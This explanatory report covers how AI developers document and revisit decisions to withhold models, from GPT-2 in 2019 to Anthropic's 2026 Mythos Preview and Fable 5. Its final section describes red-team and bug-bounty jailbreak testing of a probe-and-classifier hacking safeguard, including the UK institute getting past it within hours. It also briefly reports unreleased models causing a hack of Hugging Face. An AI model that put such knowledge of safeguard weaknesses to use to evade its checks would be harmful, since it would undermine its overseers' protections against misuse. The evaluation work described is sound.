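# How AI developers document, preserve and revisit decisions not to release

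## What is a decision not to release, and who makes it?

A decision not to release is an AI developer's decision to keep a model, feature or tool from some or all outside users. It can be permanent, last for a fixed time, or hold until some condition is met. The practice became prominent in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. By 2026, developers faced the same question of whether to release the most capable AI systems.

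A decision not to release is often reopened, perhaps because a rival has launched something similar or because the engineers have a better filter. By then, the people who made it may work elsewhere. How much their judgement still counts depends a good deal on what they wrote down and whether anyone reads it.

### The steps from training to open weights

Each model discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text, images or code. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment published in February 2026. Developers start with pre-training, in which the model processes an enormous body of data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They then repeatedly refine and test the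 model, a stage called post-training, until it meets their specifications.

The next step is usually internal deployment, in which the company that made the model uses it, whether or not outsiders can use it too. A developer that wants outside users can begin with limited access, giving the model only to people and organisations it has selected and vetted. General availability opens the model to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms, through an app or a programming interface that lets the customer's own software send requests. The developer still controls the weights at each of these stages. If it then publishes the weights, a step called open weights, anyone can download the model, run it and alter it.

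Few models go through every step. Many commercial models stop at general availability, and some developers publish weights on the day of launch. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides access more finely, into six levels from fully closed to fully open, and points out that at the closed end only a select group within the company may know that the system exists, even after training has finished.

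A "no" can fall anywhere along the way:

| Step | What a "no" can look like |
|---|---|
| Training | The developer stops a training run, postpones it or never starts it |
| Internal deployment | Staff may test the model but may not use it for their work, or only some teams may |
| Limited access | No outsider gets the model, or the developer turns away certain applicants or uses |
| General availability | Selected partners keep their access and the public gets none, or gets a restricted version |
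| Open weights | The developer sells access to the model and keeps the weights to itself |

### Kinds of negative decision

The simplest kind is withholding, where the developer has a finished model and gives no outsider access to it. Solaiman's examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. The public knew that both existed, but only the developers could study them. In a delay, the developer intends to release the model but postpones it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and revision before it released GPT-4. Unless someone has stated a date or a condition for release, a model that is "not ready yet" is for practical purposes withheld.

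Staged release makes a system available in steps, by model size, user group or set of functions, with a review between steps at which the developer can decide to stop. This only works if the developer keeps control of the system between steps, and developers sometimes lose it. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Solaiman recounts that the weights leaked 12 days later.

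A decision not to release can also be partial, and partial decisions are easy to miss because from outside they look like launches. A developer can release a model but use safeguards to withhold part of what it can do. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a released system can do, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A developer can also keep the strongest version and sell a weaker one. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to keep the large model and use it to train cheaper ones for customers.

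Withdrawal after launch is hard to miss, since users notice when something they relied on disappears. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists recalling a model from the market as a proper response when a risk remains unacceptable, along with adding protections and halting deployment. A decision never to build a model leaves the least evidence, because there is nothing to test and no product for users to miss. Companies do provide for such decisions in their written policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eight included conditions for halting development and nine included conditions for halting deployment.

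Companies can hold a model back for reasons other than safety, and those reasons may be more common. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about future models able to speed up AI research itself. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for keeping them internal was advantage over competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. Scarce computing power came up in 10, and worries about security or about capabilities spreading in only 6. Pressure to earn revenue, a reason to release, also came up in 10. These are predictions from a small group (182 people were invited), so the exact counts don't mean much. But the motive matters a great deal later, because a company that held a model back for lack of chips can reverse the decision when it gets them, without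 having to answer a safety argument.

### Why a refusal is easier to undo than a release

A developer that withholds a model's weights can release them at any later time, but it cannot take them back once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the subject.

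A developer cannot fully withdraw weights once they are public, because people save them on their own machines and post them elsewhere. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete the rest. If the developer finds a flaw in a hosted model, it can fix the flaw for everybody at once, whereas a fix to open weights helps only those who choose to install it. Users can also remove the safeguards from open weights with some further training.

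Hosted access is an intermediate option. The developer can watch how people use the model, shut out abusers and go back to an earlier version. It is still not fully reversible, because competitors may already have trained their own models on the outputs, a technique called distillation, and those models remain after the developer switches off the original.

Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set their warning thresholds lower, since no later control will make up for a mistake. A single decision to release open weights also settles the question permanently, whereas a refusal has to be upheld every time the question comes up. If each review has a one-in-ten chance of overturning the refusal, regardless of what happened at the last one, the chance that it still stands after ten reviews is about 35% (0.9^10), even if nothing about the model or the world has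 changed. These numbers are invented, and real reviews influence one another, but this is probably the best simple argument for keeping a record. If later reviewers can see the original reasons, the outcome depends less on how often somebody asks.

Refusing to release a model also has drawbacks. Open weights let researchers without much money study and adapt a model, and let defenders run it on their own machines. Releasing the weights later does not recover the benefits lost in the meantime. For models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may well outweigh the added risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A refusal can also fail if someone steals the weights. There was no publicly confirmed case of this as of December 2025, though security at some companies may not stop a sophisticated attacker.

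### Use inside the company

A developer may use a model internally without releasing it to customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal use differs from public use. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and are not available to customers. They may also give a model access that customers do not get, letting it read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch new training runs.

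*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a statement by the developer Anthropic that Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release in 2026, was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a story for the news site Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Mills also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that unreleased models had caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal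 doesn't make it safe".

A decision not to release a model determines who outside the company may use it, but not what the company itself does with it. The usual vocabulary blurs this distinction. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use. Readers may therefore disagree about whether a promise not to deploy a dangerous model also forbids employees to work with it.

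### Who decides

The work usually divides into four roles, though job titles vary. Staff test the model and write up the results. A review group, often drawn from several departments, weighs the results and makes a recommendation. One or more executives decide, and the board of directors oversees them. OpenAI (2025) described an advisory group that assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. In an update on its safety practices, OpenAI also said that leadership would brief a board committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would then learn about the tests from the executives it oversees, which is one reason to want the results in writing.

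Developers assign the final decision to different people. In the policies that METR compared, as they stood in December 2025, Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist, Microsoft gives it to executive officers or their delegates, and Naver sends the matter to the board. Cohere comes closest to having a decision owner, a named person who has authority over the decision and answers for it.

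Under Meta's policy, a leadership team reviewed a model's remaining risk and could then ask for more testing, require more protections, or approve the release. The options at that stage did not include refusing release outright, although Meta committed elsewhere to stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risks. A model can therefore stay unreleased through repeated requests for further work without anyone deciding against release, leaving no refusal for a later reviewer to find.

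### Three kinds of document

The internal decision record is a dated document stating what the company decided, who decided it, the evidence, the objections and the conditions. Outsiders seldom see one. The public account is what the company tells everyone else in a blog post, an interview or a system card (a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found). The standing policy is set before any particular case arises. For severe risks, it is usually a frontier safety policy, a developer's published rules for assessing such risks and deciding what measures those risks require.

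In its standing policy, which METR quotes at length, OpenAI commits to documenting its advisory group's decision and reasoning, which would create an internal record. It also commits to publishing test results and its reasons for the deployment decision, which would create a public account. But the commitment to publish covers only major deployments, so it does not apply to a model that OpenAI decides not to deploy at all.

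Regulation can also lead companies to document launches more than refusals. Some frameworks, as Ziosi and colleagues note, require companies to give their reasons for proceeding with a deployment. This is unfortunate, because a later executive could learn why the company held back only from an internal record. A policy doesn't record individual decisions, and a public account leaves out whatever the company considers too sensitive or embarrassing to print.

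### What outsiders can see

Outsiders learn of a decision not to release a system when the company announces it, an insider leaks it, or a lawsuit reveals it. No one inspects AI companies for such decisions. Kwon and Casper contrast AI developers' voluntary disclosure about internal systems with the oversight of American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and of drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before and during testing.

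Each route gives a biased sample. Companies announce only the refusals they are willing to discuss, leaks come from people who are worried or aggrieved, and courts see only the documents relevant to a dispute. Leaks can also reveal little about actual decisions. The story by Mills draws on more than two dozen sources and describes their fears and the arguments inside both companies about whether to release future models or even train them. It does not identify any decision, date or decision-maker, so readers cannot tell whether either company has decided not to release or train a model.

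The bigger gap is in the cases that never become public. If a company quietly decides not to release something, outsiders see nothing unless it later changes its mind, and then they see what looks like an ordinary launch. The public cases can show what happened after particular refusals, but outsiders can't use them to work out how often companies stick to a refusal.

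## What happened to the AI models held back between 2019 and 2023?

In the best-known early cases, OpenAI held back GPT-2, Google held back its chatbots and image generators, and Anthropic held back the first Claude. These models were far weaker than those of 2026, and no developer had yet published a frontier safety policy. Each company eventually released the model or something built on the same technology, which makes it possible to trace what became of the original reasons.

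### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent English, but it usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the training data and training code.

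OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might lead to. In the announcement, OpenAI did not state what would have to change before it reconsidered, but it promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

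OpenAI changed the plan sooner than that, in May, when it adopted staged release by model size and began sharing the two largest versions with selected partners in AI and security.

| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Concern about misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | More risk than the small version, much less than the largest; many others could already train something similar |
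| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; readers found its articles almost as credible as real ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | Little further gain in credibility; no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so anyone comparing the posts may count more models than existed.)

Between stages, OpenAI watched for misuse and for signs that others were catching up. In May it listed the factors behind its decision, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might publish an equivalent, what experts inferred about uses nobody could observe, and how much people wanted the model for good purposes. It did not explain how it weighed them. Four research partners studied the larger versions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation,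 and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect the model's text after someone trained the model further.

By August much of the evidence supported caution. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. When OpenAI announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version, it wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

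Detection was also poor. OpenAI thought a practical detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, and existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. If one article in a hundred is machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would correctly flag 95 articles out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495, so about five accusations in six would be false. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be false.

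The August post also came close to setting a condition for withholding the largest model, rather than one for reopening a decision to withhold it. OpenAI planned to release the model within a few months, but a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Cornell researchers had asked people to score the credibility of its text out of 10, and the averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company said was not good enough to rely on alone. It published the detector for others to study, while admitting that this could help people evade it. Other developers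 had released larger models since August, but OpenAI said it was keeping to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

Researchers at Middlebury, one of OpenAI's partners, had meanwhile shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, by adapting it themselves for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. OpenAI reported this and released the model, without explaining why it was not the kind of finding it had had in mind in August. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of it, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. How people had used the smaller versions was also only indirect evidence of how they would use the largest.

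The credibility comparison has a weakness that any staged release shares. OpenAI compared the full model with a version it had published three months earlier. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so steps that each look small can add up to a large change. By November, nobody could recall the 774-million-parameter version, so OpenAI was right to ask how much risk the full model would add. It should have applied a stricter test in August, before releasing the smaller version.

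OpenAI showed some respect for its earlier decision when it made the later one. It held its six-month review, returned to the misuse concern and published evidence on both sides. But it made the history look slightly neater than it was. In November it wrote of its "original staged release plan", although the February announcement had not promised any larger versions. Readers can easily spot the discrepancy because OpenAI added the May update to the February page and kept the original text.

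Critics attacked OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 from the start. According to The Decoder's 2026 retrospective, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, some AI researchers dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Others complained that it hurt research, since academics cannot check or build on a model they cannot run. The day after the announcement, a fast.ai post, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), set out a case for release because its author believed that side had received little careful thought. The author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent.

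Defenders of OpenAI's decision replied that fake text had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for facts. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they release.

As of August, none of the groups that had replicated GPT-2 had published a full-sized version, though Huyen was right that replication was easy. The software company Hugging Face declined to release the large model, and researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the large versions of Grover, a similar system. So the delay seems to have gained at least six months, largely because other people chose to go along with it. Solaiman noted in 2023 that some experts still recommended staged release, but in The Decoder's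 view, the industry dropped the idea and instead began adding safeguards before launching.

### Google's chatbots and image generators

Google's refusals are harder to follow because most of what outsiders know about them comes from people's memories. The fullest account is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2023. It begins with Meena, a chatbot that the engineer Daniel De Freitas started as a side project. Google described Meena in a 2020 research paper, and the team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, recalled that Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Google had adopted its seven AI principles in 2018.

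Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern language models, joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed two prerecorded conversations with it on stage, but executives still declined to offer a public demonstration. People familiar with the matter said that Pichai personally asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but would not promise a release. The two left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company considered a release in May 2022 but dropped it when his claims caused internal controversy. In August 2022 Google let consumers try a limited version through an app called AI Test Kitchen.

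Google took a similar line on generative tools more broadly. About four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, an Associated Press interviewer asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google research executive, about public access. Ghahramani said that Google would not let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls", at least "not at this stage" (reprinted in Fortune, 2023). This was a clear public refusal, but he did not say what controls would have been enough.

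Some staff interviewed for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) recalled other motives. They said that Google kept its best technology out of products for fear of bad publicity, for instance if a model showed bias. Microsoft had received such publicity in 2016, when users goaded its chatbot Tay into praising Hitler. A chatbot that gave one answer instead of a page of links would also leave less room for advertisements and might make Google liable for harmful answers. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethics team before an acrimonious departure, thought the company had no business reason strong enough to risk its reputation. These motives may all have been real, but a company can quickly set aside concerns about its reputation when a rival's product becomes popular.

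Reporting on Google after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 draws on internal documents as well as people's recollections. The *New York Times* obtained internal memos and audio showing that Pichai had reassigned teams to AI products, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. CNBC acquired documents about a project called Atlas, part of a "code red" response in which staff tested chat products based on LaMDA. The most informative document was a slide presentation that *New York Times* reporters reviewed in January 2023, in a story that the Deccan Herald reprinted. It showed that a panel of executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council had met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to discuss planned products, including Image Generation Studio, a tool for creating and editing images that was due in May 2023. Google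 planned more than 20 new products for 2023.

The presentation also described how the standard would change. Google would prioritize accuracy and safety for a search engine with chatbot features. For other products the standard would be lower, and Google would try to limit hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. It would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted and let development teams do some of their own reviews. A fast track called the Green Lane would speed up approval by the staff who checked products for fairness and ethics. Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the main risks, but not fairness, which was one of the two reasons Nemade remembered for refusing Meena.

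In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the technology that De Freitas and Shazeer had worked on. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* reported that almost 7,000 people saw an employee's internal message asking the company not to launch it. In March two reviewers recommended in a written risk evaluation that Google block the launch. Two people familiar with the process told the *New York Times*, in a report reprinted by Communications Today, that Jen Gennai, who led the review team, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should proceed, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions in the evaluation and added further risks. Bard opened to the public as a preview soon afterwards. Gennai said a group of senior leaders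 had approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

Google explained the reversal by saying that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was imperfect. It also said that LaMDA had improved on measures of safety and accuracy, which is at least relevant to a safety objection. A spokesman's only comment on the earlier refusals was that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". This comes close to a quiet reversal, in which a developer releases a model without mentioning the earlier refusal or addressing the reasons for it. The many reviews suggest that Google has written records of the refusals, but if so, it has not made them public.

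### The Claude of 2022

Three of the seven people who signed OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, left and helped found Anthropic in 2021. In 2022 they faced a similar choice about their own model, and this time made it privately.

Anthropic's earliest public statement about its decision to hold back Claude appears to be a few lines in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research "rather than public deployments". In the same passage, it announced that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

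Later accounts give different reasons for the delay. In July 2023, Roose reported in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that Anthropic had held the model back because employees feared how people might misuse it. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, described it as Dario Amodei's own decision, made in summer 2022 to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut." In early 2025, at a Council on Foreign Relations event published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei cited both uncertainty about the model's safety and reluctance to start a race. He put the delay at roughly six months, which fits Perrigo's date for the decision. Counted from spring 2022, when Anthropic says it trained the model,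 the delay lasted most of a year.

These accounts need not conflict, since people often have several reasons for a decision. But each reason implies a different test for when to stop waiting. If Anthropic feared starting a race, that reason no longer applied after ChatGPT's release, because the race had begun. If it feared misuse, it still needed better safeguards or evidence that the danger was small, because ChatGPT's release did not make Claude harder to misuse. If it mainly wanted its staff to concentrate on research, it could reconsider whenever it had people to spare. The March 2023 statement fits the race explanation best, which is some evidence that Amodei did not come up with that explanation afterwards.

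Amodei returned to the subject on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said that Anthropic had waited until "someone else did" release a model and then felt free to follow, and that the delay had probably given the world a few months and probably lost the company the lead in consumer AI. He called the decision "public" and "well documented". It is public, but the accounts above all date from 2023 or later, and none quotes a memo, minute or email from 2022. Anthropic may well have such papers, but outsiders have only the recollections of people who already knew how things had turned out.

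It is hard to say whether the refusal did any good. Amodei compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by releasing its model, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back. If he is right, a company that holds back alone can delay the race only until another releases. Google was also holding back in the autumn of 2022, but the race started anyway when OpenAI went ahead with a release.

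Holding a model back may also help by showing rivals and governments that a company means what it says. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made this argument in October 2023. It treated Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that is believable because the company gives something up by taking it. But a signal works only on people who can see it, and Anthropic explained its restraint in March 2023, after Google had announced Bard.

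Because the rule was unwritten, people later disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. Some people who follow AI safety came to believe, from conversations with Amodei and from the lines in *Core views*, that Anthropic had promised never to release a model ahead of the public state of the art. They felt misled in March 2024, when it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. Others answered that Anthropic had never made such a promise, and neither side could point to a text that settled the argument.

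### What a later reader can reconstruct

Of these refusals, GPT-2's would be the easiest for a new employee to reconsider using only public material. OpenAI published its reason, its doubts, the factors it considered, its partners' findings and each change of plan, with dates. The posts name the people who wrote them and some of those who commented on drafts. They don't show who had the final say, whether anyone inside objected, or how much misuse would have stopped the last release. The employee, or any outsider, could still compare the reasons OpenAI gave in February with those it gave in November.

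The public knows more about how Google documented its decisions to release models than its decisions to hold them back. Reporters saw slides about faster reviews and heard in detail how Gennai edited the Bard evaluation, but the refusals to release Meena and LaMDA are known mainly from what former staff told journalists. This is probably because the launches, not the refusals, alarmed the staff who talked to reporters in early 2023. From these accounts, a new employee would know that Meena had failed a safety and fairness standard, but not which tests it had failed or whether Bard would have passed them.

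Interviews given afterward identify who made the decision about Claude and offer a plausible motive. They cannot show whether Anthropic decided in 2022 to wait for a rival to release first, or only concluded in 2023 that a rival's release was enough reason to release Claude. A short, dated note from the time could settle the question.

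## How was the 2026 decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview recorded and revisited?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and nine weeks later it released a slightly more capable model to the public. Anthropic published much more about its reasoning than it had about the first Claude, so outsiders can follow most of the decision in documents from the time instead of later interviews. A US government order then led Anthropic to withdraw the new model for almost three weeks, and the government published very little about its reasons.

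### The decision in April

Anthropic's first recorded decision about Mythos Preview was to test it before employees could use it widely. Early in training, the company saw signs that the model would be very capable, and for the first time it set aside 24 hours to test an early version internally. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February.

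Outsiders first heard of the model about two weeks before the official announcement, when a misconfigured publishing system exposed a blog post about it, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the post, Anthropic warned of coming models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The company had therefore put its main worry in writing before it knew how the public would react.

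On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave limited access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

The system card is more than 240 pages long and has a short section on the release decision. Anthropic wrote there that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill would help attackers if anyone could use the model. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) quoted Anthropic's figures for a test of turning known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts,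 while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

This account is unusually informative for a public one, but it is incomplete as a decision record. Anthropic wrote "we decided" without saying who made the decision. Elsewhere in the card, it explained that an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final judgement on how a new model changes the company's assessment of catastrophic risk, but that is a separate question from whether to release the model. The section on the release decision omits the date of the decision, what other options staff considered, and whether anyone objected.

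### The footnote about the Responsible Scaling Policy

In a footnote to that section, Anthropic wrote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This is Anthropic's frontier safety policy, and in the card the company applied it to chemical and biological weapons, to models that act against their developers' intentions, and to AI that dramatically speeds up research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all three areas, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. It covered hacking, the main reason for holding the model back, in a separate chapter.

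The policy had not required Anthropic to withhold the model, and no threshold in it applied to reversing that decision. If the policy had contained a threshold for hacking, with a list of required safeguards, anyone reopening the decision would have had to show that those safeguards were in place. Without that threshold, Anthropic could decide for itself how much protection was enough.

This freedom has some merit, since Anthropic used it to withhold a model over a danger that its policy did not require it to act on. A company that did only what its rules required might have released the model. But the policy would also have allowed Anthropic to reverse the decision a week later.

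A second set of rules, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, does cover hacking, in two tiers. In June the company placed its newer and stronger model in the lower tier, for models that still need human input to complete large-scale attacks. It added that it had "chosen" to apply further safeguards, so by its own account it was going beyond what this framework required too.

### How the condition changed

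Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), came close to setting a condition for reopening the decision. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but its "eventual goal" was to let users deploy "Mythos-class" models safely. That required progress on safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model.

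Strictly speaking, Anthropic never reversed its decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because it replaced the model instead. It did reconsider whether to release any model of that kind to the public. Writing the condition for the whole class was sensible, because a condition attached to one model would have been useless nine weeks later, when a stronger model arrived under a different name.

Anthropic returned to the subject that spring in a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.8, which 9to5Mac (2026) quoted, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

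| 2026 | What Anthropic wrote about releasing models of this class |
|---|---|
| 7 April | It needs to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs |
| 22 May | No company, including Anthropic, has safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that could cause severe harm |
| Late May | Such models need stronger safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic is making swift progress; it plans a release to all customers soon |
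| 2 June | It has yet to develop the highly robust safeguards it needs |
| 9 June | Its safeguards are now robust enough for general release |

The answer changed from no to yes in a week, but the statements of 2 and 9 June may be compatible, since testing was already well under way. By 5 June a public contest to break the safeguards had drawn about 100,000 attempts. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. Perhaps the safeguards existed on 2 June but Anthropic did not yet trust them. Anthropic did not explain in the launch post what had still been missing or which result had settled the question.

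In the launch post, Anthropic also restated its April standard for release in stricter terms. It described having hoped, in April, to release such models once its safeguards were "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", although in the April announcement it had referred only to making progress.

### The case for releasing Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released its new model as Claude Fable 5, for general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners. The two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic's decision on Fable 5 was a partial decision not to release, because the public got the model without some of its abilities.

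The danger had not shrunk since April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 produced a working attack on Firefox in 88.4% of attempts, against 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview about equally good at hacking overall, although Mythos Preview had broken into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 failed to. Anthropic could not argue that it had overestimated the risk, so its case for release depended on the safeguards.

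Those safeguards against hacking work in two stages. A detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation. Suspicious activity triggers a classifier, a separate AI model that helps decide whether to block the request. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests, and the user gets a notice. If this works every time, a would-be hacker gets nothing from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 did not already offer.

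It won't work every time, because people find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock a single task. A universal jailbreak unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once, and it was the kind Anthropic worried about most. The company reported these tests, among others:

| Tester | What the tester attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short, mostly simple tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
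| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours; two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak; one method that worked on a Firefox task, after five days of adapting it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A jailbreak for single questions within hours; partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |

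Anthropic prominently reported in its launch post that more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. It disclosed the limits of that testing in the system card. The 1,000 hours were an estimate, and the contestants spent them attacking an older model with similar but not identical defences. They also could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker might do.

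The UK institute's result worries me more than the bounty reassures me, if a reader has to choose between them.

The institute had the launch version of the safeguards, and its staff were still making progress when Anthropic released the model. They cautioned that their findings were interim and came from a compressed schedule, and they advised against using them to rank Fable 5 against other models. They had not gotten the model to reliably carry out a long attack from start to finish. Even so, Anthropic could have waited for them to complete their work.

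Anthropic also reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This matters commercially because it shows how rarely the safeguards affect ordinary customers, but it is not evidence that the safeguards stop attackers.

### Whether Anthropic met its own condition

The April condition was not measurable as Anthropic wrote it. It included no test, number or date, and Anthropic did not say who would judge whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic ultimately made that judgment itself. Outside testers supplied evidence, but nothing in the launch documents suggests that any of them could have stopped the release.

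Anthropic came closest to setting a measurable standard in the June system card, where it wrote that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It published the standard together with the results, so readers cannot tell whether it chose the standard before it had the results. Whether Fable 5 passed also depends on what counts as withstanding an attack. The UK institute got answers to single questions within hours, while longer attacks remained unreliable after days.

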